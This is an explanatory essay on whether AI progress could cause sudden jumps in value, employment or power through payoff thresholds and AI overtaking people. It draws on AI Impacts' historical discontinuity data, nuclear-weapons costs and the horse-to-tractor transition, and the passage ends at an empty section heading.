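# Thresholds in the impact of AI: overtaking people and crossing economic break-even points

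## What is claimed and how a discontinuity is measured

People who make threshold arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that even if AI systems improve steadily, there could be sudden changes in what the systems are worth, how many people have work, or who holds power. They argue that hardly any employer has a reason to use a machine that does a job slightly worse than the people who already do it, but a great many would if next year's machine did the job slightly better than those people, although the two machines barely differ.

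In this debate, capability means how well an AI system performs on some measure, regardless of what that performance is worth. A payoff threshold is a level of capability above which results become much more valuable, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. The human-competition threshold is the payoff threshold that supposedly lies where AI goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better.

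Both arguments appear under these names in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which the research group AI Impacts first published on 23 February 2018. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) They are the last two of its eleven reasons to expect a sudden break near AGI, and the second is partly meant to fill a gap in the first. AI Impacts noted that even if jumps in value were common, there would still need to be a reason why AI should be especially prone to them. The human-competition argument provides one, since a new technology rarely overtakes anything as widespread and important as people. AI Impacts nevertheless judged both arguments weak, the first because developers will spend heavily to reach a valuable threshold, which uses up much of the gain, and the second because people differ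 too much in skill to form a single threshold.

The idea is much older. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who speculated in 1959 that no machine would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would be short. The same paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in 1998 that extra AI capability would become dramatically more useful near the human level and attract more funding. In Bostrom's account the extra funding comes after the threshold, whereas in AI Impacts' objection it comes before.

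The verdict of "weak" was tentative. Grace (2018) announced the collection a day later in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, explaining that years of debate had changed few minds, so a written summary seemed a good start. She did not find any of the arguments very compelling, but many people who had thought about the matter gave a sudden local takeoff substantial probability, so she concluded that she was probably missing something.

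### Sizing a discontinuity

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. Its example is computer chess, where the top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a little over five years of earlier progress.

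AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which also subtracts the time that really passed. For a measure that had been rising in a straight line it is

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value.

Suppose the last record was 600 units and progress had been running at two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 units five years later, it represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century's worth of progress that arrives all at once after a century with none is a discontinuity of zero years.

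The size of a discontinuity depends on the trend it is measured against, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the best AI system could handle 32 of every 100 insurance claims two years ago, 36 last year and 40 this year, and that next year's system handles 64. If the trend is a straight line of four claims a year, the extra 24 claims are six years of progress in one, so the discontinuity is five years. If the trend is instead growth of about 12 percent a year, which also fits the early figures, the same advance is a little over four years of progress, and the discontinuity is about three years. Real cases can be far more sensitive to the choice of trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) put the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already bending upward toward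 infinity.

The chess example also changed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years of progress. The test had adopted new hardware just as a much stronger program entered it, so some of the jump came from the change in the test. However, other rating lists, which had kept their hardware, also jumped at around that time.

The definition excludes measures that go from zero to one. When a factory builds the first scooter of some brand, the number of such scooters jumps by infinitely many years of past progress, because there had been none. Every measure that starts at zero has a jump like this, whereas breaks in an existing trend are rare, so AI Impacts treats the two separately. It adds that if the new thing mattered, some broader, older measure should jump too. With AI, the first machine-written report takes the number of such reports from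 zero to one, but the more informative measure is the cost of getting a good report, whoever or whatever writes it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts a discontinuity as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress on the old trend, and as large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the old trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. The chess jump falls short of the ten-year threshold. Across 38 trends, the group found ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this frequency is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. Still, Grace had expected fewer, and the 2018 verdicts relied on a base rate that AI Impacts at the time called extremely low.

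### Jumps, kinks and steep rises

People use "sudden" for at least three shapes of curve. A jump is an abrupt change in the level of a quantity, as when one more gram moves a parcel into the next weight band and raises the postage. A kink is an abrupt change in slope without a jump in level. Weekly pay has a kink where overtime begins, because the forty-first hour adds more than the fortieth did. A smooth but steep rise has no jump or kink, but the quantity changes a lot in a short time. One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly* gives the example of digital cameras, which remained a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, and then dominated the market within a couple of years.

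Steady progress can produce a real jump when a second requirement has been holding it back. Grace describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic this way. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually from 1903, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the ocean, which ships held, until their range reached about 1,600 miles. They had enough range in 1919, and the record then reflected years of gains in speed all at once. The crossing was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic at 351 years.

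Overtaking people on a single task looks more like a kink, at least in a simple model from Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog. The model assumes that people make errors at a constant rate, the AI system's error rate falls exponentially, and whoever errs less makes the decision. For example, if people get 8 decisions in 100 wrong and the system gets 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 wrong in successive years, the number of correct decisions per hundred is 92, 92, 92, 96, 98 and 99. The system adds nothing until it errs less than people do. The gains then begin at once and shrink each year, and no year brings a leap out of proportion to its neighbours. On a graph that covers fifty years, the same figures look like a step, as Freedom to Tinker notes of its own curve. Whether a change counts as a jump therefore depends partly on how closely one looks, and a business that reviews its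 staffing once a year will miss gradual changes within the year.

Measured AI capability has also had a kink. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many AI tests on a common scale, locates it in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. Capability began to rise about twice as fast, without a jump in its level. Kinks and jumps do tend to occur together. In AI Impacts' collection, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

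### Breaks, speed and dates

A discontinuity is a break from the trend, whether the trend is fast or slow. A measure that doubles every three months for a decade changes the world quickly without departing from its trend. Breaks can also occur where progress has been slow. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a ceramic put it what AI Impacts calculates as 140 years ahead of trend. Neither the speed of progress nor the presence of a break determines when AI will reach a given level. AI could match people at most work by 2030 without a break, or in 2060 by a leap.

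AI developers have had to turn this distinction into rules, because some of their safety thresholds refer to a speed-up in AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes one such threshold: a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper recommends computing the trend over a fixed past period. If the baseline moved with the data, a continuous acceleration would keep raising it, and progress could become many times faster without counting as a break.

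Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on what it is plotted against. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general capability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems came to do most AI research, research effort could increase sharply, and capability that rose smoothly with effort would appear to jump when plotted against time.

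### What might jump

The claim that AI's impact will be sudden could refer to any of these quantities:

- capability, such as the share of test problems that a system solves;
- the share of work that AI does, in one firm or in an economy;
- net value, which is what the results are worth minus everything spent to get them;
- employment, in an occupation or overall;
- the ability to win a conflict, whether commercial, political or military.

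A jump in one measure need not mean a jump in the next. Suppose a firm pays people $50 for each report they check, and an equally good AI system costs $51 a report in March and $49 in April. The AI's price has fallen by only about 4 percent, but if switching is free, the share of checking done by AI jumps from zero to 100 percent. The firm saves one dollar a report. The effect on employment depends on whether the firm has other work for its checkers. If two firms are bidding for a contract that goes entirely to the cheaper one, that small difference in cost can decide who wins.

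A technical measure may also jump without a matching fall in cost. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. They were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, though the evidence on cost is weak. More generally, Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 in the other measures.

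Whether AI capability shows a discontinuity can depend on how it is measured. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 AI models design machine-learning experiments on eight research problems and compared them with human experts. When judged by the quality of the final result, the models' standing relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no statistically significant break. When the same models were judged on the same problems by how much computing they needed to reach a given score, their standing doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. A likely reason for the difference is that results improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher reaches the expert's final score much sooner. With only eight problems, the uncertainty is wide (1.7 to 5.0 months for the recent doubling time), and a weaker break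 in the final scores could have gone undetected.

### Why it matters for warning

AI Impacts studied discontinuities because two scenarios that worry people arguably require a large one: one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a single deployment of AI determining the outcome for everyone. Discontinuities also matter because they leave less time to prepare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that if capabilities arrive roughly when expected, developers can build tests and safeguards beforehand, and that less predictable improvements require wider and costlier safety margins. On this view, occasional surprises are tolerable if they are neither very large nor spread across many abilities at once. The usual forecasting method, extrapolating a trend, does not help anticipate larger or broader surprises because it assumes continuity and, as *Artificial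 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts it, "cannot predict discontinuities".

That limitation is less severe for thresholds than it sounds, because the consequences are supposed to jump while capability improves smoothly. In 1957, intercontinental missiles put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of trend. Grace argues that an observer could plausibly have foreseen this, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and a ballistic missile must reach a certain speed to cover the distance at all. The forecast would have depended on knowing the width of the ocean. For AI, the corresponding figure is the level of capability at which it starts to overtake people, and it is far from obvious that there is only one such level.

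## Payoff thresholds and why investment may remove the jump

The general argument from payoff thresholds does not depend on AI overtaking people. It applies, for example, to islanders whose best boat can travel 40 kilometres and whose boats gain two kilometres of range a year. The next island is 60 kilometres away, so for nine years the improvements bring only slightly better fishing. In the tenth year a boat reaches the island and its owner can trade there, so a boat only two kilometres better than the last one earns far more.

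The argument has three premises: capability rises steadily, results become much more valuable above some level of capability, and nothing else changes at that level to cancel the gain. If all three are true, a steady rise in capability produces a jump in value. The second premise is easy to accept, since almost any technology has some distance to cover or standard to meet. People mostly dispute the third premise.

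### The investment objection

AI Impacts thinks there is better reason to expect smooth progress in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures. People who expect outsized gains from reaching some level will put more effort into reaching it, until the extra effort offsets much of the gain.

Its example is a world in which a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres a second than if they travel just under, and extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Current guns reach 100 metres a second. A maker who could sell a 500 m/s gun for a hundred times the usual price would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times the usual amount to produce one. Gun-making then becomes hardly more profitable, and buyers do not get a bargain, since the better gun costs much more. Bullet speed still goes from 100 to 500 metres a second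 in one step.

The original threshold argument goes from steady capability to a jump in value, but in the gun example capability jumps while value for money is steady. Anyone who accepts the objection should therefore still expect surprises, but in technical measures.

If crossing the threshold is worth V and costs C, the net value is V − C, and the objection is that C rises until it equals V. The net value can also be small without a race to spend. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, imagines possible projects that all get a little cheaper every year. A project that is a very good deal this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. People therefore take up each project as soon as it is worth doing, when its value barely exceeds its cost.

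As an invented example, suppose a boat that can reach the island would earn its owner $1 million over its life, and that building it costs $4 million today and 20 percent less each year. After six years it costs about $1.05 million, so nobody builds it. After seven it costs about $840,000, and the first owner makes a profit of about $160,000. An owner who builds a year later makes about $330,000, and one who builds after ten years makes about $570,000. The length of the longest voyage jumps in the seventh year, but net value only has a kink there, because it starts near zero and approaches $1 million over many years.

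AI Impacts presents the objection as a theoretical argument and admits that it does not know how well the evidence supports it.

### When the objection weakens

The gun makers in the example know exactly where the threshold is, can direct their effort at it, can reach it by spending more, and can charge for the whole gain. Most of these conditions hold less well for AI developers.

Suppose the gun makers only suspect that something special happens at 500 metres a second, and put the odds at one in ten. A sensible maker would then spend up to about ten times the usual amount, not a hundred. If the suspicion proves correct, most of the hundredfold gain remains after that spending, so net value jumps. Over many such bets the makers roughly break even, since nine in ten come to nothing. When the threshold is uncertain, then, the objection still more or less holds on average but not for individual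 breakthroughs, which are what people who worry about discontinuities have in mind.

AI developers often learn where a threshold was by crossing it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance on a direct measure, such as next-word prediction, from the real problems it can solve. Performance on the direct measure improves continuously as developers spend more on computing power, but new abilities may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict. A company can budget for better next-word prediction but will have trouble predicting exactly how good it must get before the model can settle an insurance claim.

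The company may not be trying to settle insurance claims. When it trains a larger general model, it pays once for improvement on thousands of tasks. If the new model crosses a threshold in checking contracts, no extra spending offsets the gain on that task. The objection might still hold for total value across tasks. A company decides on a training run by adding up what it expects to earn from all of them, and if the thresholds are well scattered, each new model crosses a few and total value rises fairly smoothly.

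It would fail if one improvement took a model across many thresholds at once. Something like this has arguably happened already. Pilz and colleagues point out that language models trained with little computing power struggle to write coherent sentences, while models trained with more write well enough to power chatbots and many other applications. However, they describe this improvement as rapid but continuous, and think most such thresholds are gradual.

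A cheap discovery could also produce a jump. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers what would happen if somebody outside an AI company found a new technique for getting much more out of a model the company had already released. If the technique needed only ordinary access to the model, users everywhere would suddenly gain the new abilities without anyone having invested on a matching scale.

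It is less clear whether developers can charge for the gain. Pilz and colleagues expect that when an advance first makes an ability possible, only the companies with the most computing power will be able to exploit it, perhaps with a complete monopoly for a while. That supports the objection, because a company that expects a monopoly has reason to spend heavily to get it. But the monopoly may be short. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer that expects rivals within two years will spend no more than it can earn before they arrive, and customers get the rest of the gain as prices fall.

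Innovation seems to bring large benefits to people other than those who invest in it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate by Jones and Summers that society gets back at least four dollars on average for every dollar spent on innovation. If that is even roughly right, the total gain is far larger than the investment. The remaining gain may not arrive as a jump, though, because an average return can accumulate over many years.

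The assumption that spending buys progress fits AI best. According to the same DeepMind paper, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and language models improved smoothly as developers scaled them up. Pay for labour makes up more than half of world output, so the incentive to invest is enormous. But according to the paper, developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars will probably depend on whether intermediate models show that scaling still works. If weaker models give no sign of an approaching threshold, the money may come only after someone has crossed it.

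### What the historical search found

In 2018, AI Impacts supported its objection by saying that it knew of few large discontinuities of any kind. Its search for historical cases, largely completed in 2020, tests that claim.

The AI Impacts researchers collected possible cases from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom they offered a bounty. They then chose measures for which they could find data. This gave them 38 trends across 21 case studies, ranging from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. They found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the trends.

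In 2018 the group had verified about five such discontinuities. By 2020 it had counted 88, which came from 63 events, and 39 of the 88 were worth at least a century of earlier progress. Most of them occurred in trends so irregular that a departure does not mean much. Grace judged that only 15 events stood clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, and ten of those were worth more than a century:

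| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
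| George Washington Bridge | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten events are Atlantic crossings. An ocean is a very clear natural threshold, because an aircraft or cable that reaches only halfway is useless for crossing it. Telegraphs, aircraft and rockets were already working over shorter distances. Grace suspects that the value of a crossing also helps to explain the George Washington Bridge, which joins New York to New Jersey and has become the busiest motor bridge in the world. Other cases look different, such as the *Great Eastern*, which seems to have been built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a gigantic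 ship would be a good idea. It ran at a loss for years.

It is much less clear that the ocean crossings produced equally large jumps in value. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable also stopped working after about a month. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the first non-stop flight, and several teams were competing for it. Much as in the gun example, money went toward reaching a threshold whose location everyone knew, and speed did jump. However, the search measured the speed of the crossing, not its value after costs.

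Discontinuities were concentrated in product features, which are good to have but are not the main purpose of a product. This gives the objection some support. AI Impacts also followed six trends in how well products did their main job, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. It found only two discontinuities in those six, neither as large as a century of progress at the earlier rate. We would expect this pattern if people work hardest on what they care about most and can find plenty of small improvements. However, six trends is a small sample, and very few of the 38 trends measured value after costs.

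### Nuclear weapons

The only case AI Impacts offered in support of its objection was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 years if it was linear.

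Early nuclear bombs did not, however, make explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, producing one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace. Including development, the average for the nine bombs built by 1946 was about $111,000 a ton. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and the same explosive power from ammonium nitrate about $5,600.

These numbers are rough. The cost of a single bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks the pilot whether he knows what his bomb cost. The prices for ordinary explosives exclude the rest of the bomb, so they probably understate the cost of conventional bombing. The comparison can rule out an enormous improvement in cost per ton, but not a modest one.

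Grace argues that the bomb does not fit the gun example, at least in the version where projects slowly become cheap enough to be worthwhile, even though it was a huge technical advance with an equally huge cost. A few years before the bomb, even physicists generally did not think such a weapon possible, so nobody had considered the project and rejected it as too expensive. As soon as governments took the possibility seriously, the project seemed worth a significant share of national output.

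The version in which people spend to get there sooner may fit nuclear weapons better. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the bomb could have been cheap for its power, but that the United States, during the war, kept paying for speed until the bomb was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. The project enriched uranium by several methods in parallel, which accounted for around half its cost, and other countries later built their own bombs for much less. Grace calls these guesses speculative. If they are correct, heavy spending delayed the gain in cost-effectiveness rather than preventing it. AI Impacts gives a very rough figure of $400 per ton of TNT for a much later American plan to build 3,000 weapons.

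People also disagree about why explosive power jumped. Grace points to physics, because nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones. A nuclear explosion also needs a minimum amount of material, which seems to rule out weak early versions. Cars had no such minimum, and the first turbojet cars to overtake piston-engine cars were only slightly faster, then improved at a much steeper rate.

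A reader of Grace's article objected that designers can make very weak nuclear weapons, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had an explosive power of about ten tons of TNT. In the LessWrong discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that physics alone did not make the jump sudden, because engineers also had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium. Another participant rejected this as an attempt to explain away a real break. The minimum amount of material is a threshold, but it may not explain why the first bombs were so much more powerful than anything before them.

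The more serious problem for the investment objection is the choice of measure. Governments at war want explosives for what they can destroy. If a bomber carries ten tons, dropping 20,000 tons of TNT takes 2,000 flights, whereas one aircraft can carry a nuclear bomb of the same power. Grace notes that the aircraft and crews appear to have cost much more than the bombs they dropped. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost per ton of explosive did not. She guesses that progress generally gets smoother as the measure gets closer to what people care about, but allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception. If they are, the objection's only example partly counts against it.

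### How much a low base rate can settle

Google DeepMind takes the threshold argument more seriously than AI Impacts does but reaches a similar conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes threshold effects as the most compelling conceptual argument for a future discontinuity. Some level of coherence in reasoning, for example, might unlock very different abilities all at once. But Google DeepMind expects crossing thresholds to have minimal impact, because other fields certainly have thresholds too, and discontinuous progress is still rare in them.

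The paper's example of a threshold is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The method improves on direct answers only in models above a certain scale, although average scores with it rise smoothly as models grow. A user who always picks the better method will switch abruptly at that scale, but the quality of the answers will start to rise faster rather than jump.

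The reasoning behind the verdict is that when thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into a goal, the work divides into many smaller problems. If the goal requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one still leaves progress limited by the others. If the solutions can substitute for each other, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and a sudden gain in one tends to have little effect on the total. With a hundred equal contributions, for example, doubling one adds 1 percent. Researchers also tend to pick the easy gains first, so a single transformative insight becomes harder to find over time.

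This is a good argument about capability, but it does not quite rebut the argument from payoff thresholds. The islanders' boats improved smoothly, yet trade still started suddenly. Smooth improvement in capability is a premise of the threshold argument, so evidence for it cannot refute the conclusion. DeepMind's reasoning does count against the idea that crossing one threshold will unlock many abilities at once, the case in which investment would do least to smooth out the gains.

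DeepMind's paper takes its estimate of how rare discontinuities are from AI Impacts' historical search, so its conclusion is not independent of AI Impacts' findings. The paper applies that estimate to fields where people put great effort into improvement. But Grace listed it as an open question whether more effort makes discontinuities less likely. There were few jumps in how well products did their main job, which suggests that effort does make them less likely, but nobody in the search tested this directly.

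The base rate depends on whether one counts by trend or by year. About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large discontinuity that was clearly outside the old pattern. But many of the trends cover centuries, so the average rate was only about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. These few events supplied 14 percent of all progress in an average trend. The yearly rate is the better starting point for AI because the claim concerns only the stretch of its development around human-level ability. Even that rate is probably too high, given how the researchers picked their trends.

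With a rate this low, the existence of thresholds is by itself a poor reason to expect a jump. Boats, guns and telegraphs all had thresholds, and so presumably did most of the technologies that never departed from their trends. Anyone who expects a jump from AI therefore has to explain what makes AI different, though the base rate doesn't rule out such an explanation. The two AI trends in the collection, chess programs and image recognition, had no substantial discontinuity, but Grace says that two is not very many, and the image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

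The collection contains even less evidence about work shifting from people to machines. Its closest case is probably Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton. AI Impacts estimates that the gin put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, although the data are poor. American cotton production appears to have grown just as fast before the gin as after it, and Grace reports that people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. Even this case is not a very close parallel, because Whitney's gin competed with earlier gins. None of the 38 trends shows what happens when a machine begins to outperform people at a wide range of work.

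## Overtaking people: how wide the range of human ability is

In the human-competition argument, as AI Impacts presents it, the people who already do the work set the level that a system has to beat. The argument therefore does not depend on a natural threshold, such as the width of the sea that an islander's boat has to cross.

If the argument is right, the low rate of past discontinuities is a poor guide to AI. A new telegraph or gun does one kind of job, usually one an older device already did, whereas people do thousands of kinds.

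However, the argument quietly assumes that people are close together in ability. Suppose an AI system's score in bookkeeping rises by five points a year. If all the bookkeepers in a city score between 95 and 105, the system passes every one of them within two years. If they are evenly spread between 50 and 150, it takes twenty years and overtakes about one in twenty of them each year. In general,

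crossing time = width of the human range ÷ AI progress per year.

A short crossing time would look like a threshold to employers, and a long one would not.

### The horse comparison

The best-known recent statement of the argument is *Horses*, an essay that Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published in December 2025. Jones writes, in a passage reproduced in Conffab's *Horses* (2025), that steam engines were invented in 1700 and improved by 20 percent every decade for two centuries. By his account, this had no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120 years, but between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. He concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly, and he draws parallels with chess and his own job.

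According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the economist Wassily Leontief used the comparison with horses in 1966 to warn of what machines might do to workers. Jones adds the claim about speed. Engines that improve by 20 percent a decade improve by only 44 percent in twenty years, so losing nine in ten horses over that period would be a very large response to a modest improvement.

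The farm statistics show a slower decline. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak at 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms in 1918. By 1930 there were 19.1 million, according to a contemporary account reproduced in *1939 horses and mules* (2013). Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that the number fell 44 percent from 1920 to 1940 and 46 percent in the following decade, which left about 7.8 million in 1950. The number therefore fell about 59 percent between 1930 and 1950. It took roughly four decades to fall 90 percent from its peak.

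| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

The decline sped up in percentage terms, but by Csorba's annual figures, farms lost no more than about 13 percent of their animals in any year between 1940 and 1958.

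Jones's description fits horses outside farming better, although it has the dates wrong. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million such horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 82 percent between 1920 and 1925.

The number of animals on farms also lags behind farmers' decisions. The total peaked in 1918, but the number of working age (three years and over) peaked only in 1923, so farmers had evidently started raising fewer foals well before they had fewer horses to work with. A farmer with a healthy ten-year-old horse might reasonably keep it even after a tractor became the better purchase. When Olmstead and Rhode analyse the change as the replacement of long-lived equipment, the shift to tractors looks much faster than historians had generally thought. Jones may therefore be more accurate about which power source was the better buy than about how many horses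 there were.

### Many thresholds on many farms

Even so, tractors overtook horses at different times for different jobs and farms. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes early gasoline tractors that were excellent at ploughing and could pull mowers and reapers, but were too heavy and too low to cultivate corn or cotton while it was growing. A general-purpose model that could do this went on wide sale in 1925. Farmers who worked with a single horse or mule had to wait until 1934 for a tractor small and cheap enough to replace it.

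Tractor adoption varied accordingly. According to Olmstead and Rhode, 45 percent of farms in the region that includes Iowa and Kansas had a tractor by 1940, compared with under 4 percent in the region that includes Alabama and Mississippi. *1938 horses and mules* (2013) shows that the number of mules, which worked mainly in southern cotton fields, did not peak until 1925. Large farms generally bought tractors before small ones. In 1940, four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

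Several historians have tried to calculate the acreage at which a tractor began to pay. Olmstead and Rhode object that farmers faced "myriad possible thresholds", because they could use tractors of various sizes for some jobs and teams of various sizes for others. A two-horse team might plough an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but be too slow to plough every acre in the season.

On any one farm, the threshold could still be sharp. Where hired workers were scarce, labour became much more expensive as soon as the work exceeded what the family could do. But the threshold varied because families and farms differed in size, and farmers could also move it themselves. In an Illinois study from 1916, about a third of the owners who said their tractor was profitable had taken on more land, adding about 120 acres on average.

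Horses also became cheaper to keep, which slowed their replacement. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The same essay covers the arrival of railways, in the century that Jones's summary skips. Railways quickly replaced coaches between Liverpool and Manchester, where 29 ran each day in early 1830 and only one by 1833. Yet railways created so much work carrying goods and passengers to and from stations that the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

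Farm horses probably differ from each other much less than workers do, yet tractors took decades to replace them because farms and tasks differed. This is a reason not to expect a single threshold for people. But factories had to build each tractor, and a farmer had to pay hundreds of dollars for it, whereas a company can copy software almost at once.

For that reason, AI overtook people more quickly in Jones's example from his own job. He and his colleagues used to answer technical questions from other staff at Anthropic. In his chart, as Conffab describes it, the number of questions that AI answers each month rises sharply from October 2024 and passes the number that people answer by early 2025. This closely matches how supporters of the human-competition threshold imagine it, though only for one task at a company that makes the AI itself. The number of questions that people answered fell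 only gradually, so the total grew, and many of the questions AI answered were probably ones that nobody would have bothered a colleague with.

### People differ, and so do their tasks

The first of AI Impacts' two objections to the general argument is that people vary too much in skill. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects some evidence. In a 1957 study, the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both examples compare people who are already good enough to be in the field. AI Impacts does not know how common such large gaps are, or how much of them comes from training.

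The other objection applies even when AI competes with only one person. An office assistant may draft letters, arrange travel and calm angry callers, and an AI system could overtake her at each of these in a different year. She would then hand over one task at a time, with no single day on which the system became better than her. AI Impacts allows an exception where an employer has to choose either the person or the machine for the whole job.

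That exception is important because an AI system's abilities are uneven. To replace a person entirely, it needs to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, AI Impacts suggests that by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars become common. But it argues that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. This doesn't work for every strength, since a computer's quick reactions don't help a driver who still has to turn the wheel.

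AI Impacts would reconsider its verdict if the human range turned out to be very narrow in a cognitive ability that matters almost everywhere. Two well-known writers on AI think something like this is true.

### The case for a narrow range

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* that a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees. People misjudge the scale, he says, by picturing the two at opposite ends. Nick Bostrom draws a similar scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If they are right, an AI system could spend years below the human range and then pass through it so fast that people hardly have time to notice.

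The main reason for this view is that human brains are much more like one another than like the brains of other animals, let alone all the other minds that could exist. If a small change in design separates an ordinary person from a genius, it may take little engineering to get an AI system from ordinary human ability to genius.

AI Impacts points out that variation among people is weak evidence about whether engineering better intelligence is easy or hard. Each generation inherits new harmful mutations, which natural selection takes time to remove, so people would differ in ability even if the brain were extremely hard to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but adding a random part wouldn't necessarily make it better. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a healthy one, yet this doesn't suggest that an AI system at the level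 of the first is almost at the level of the second.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Shockley counted what researchers produced, while Yudkowsky's scale is about how far apart minds are. Einstein could have produced as much as a thousand ordinary physicists even if a mind like his were only slightly harder to build than theirs. The threshold argument depends on how long AI takes to get from ordinary to exceptional human ability, and we can check this for tasks where it has already done so.

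### How long the crossings took

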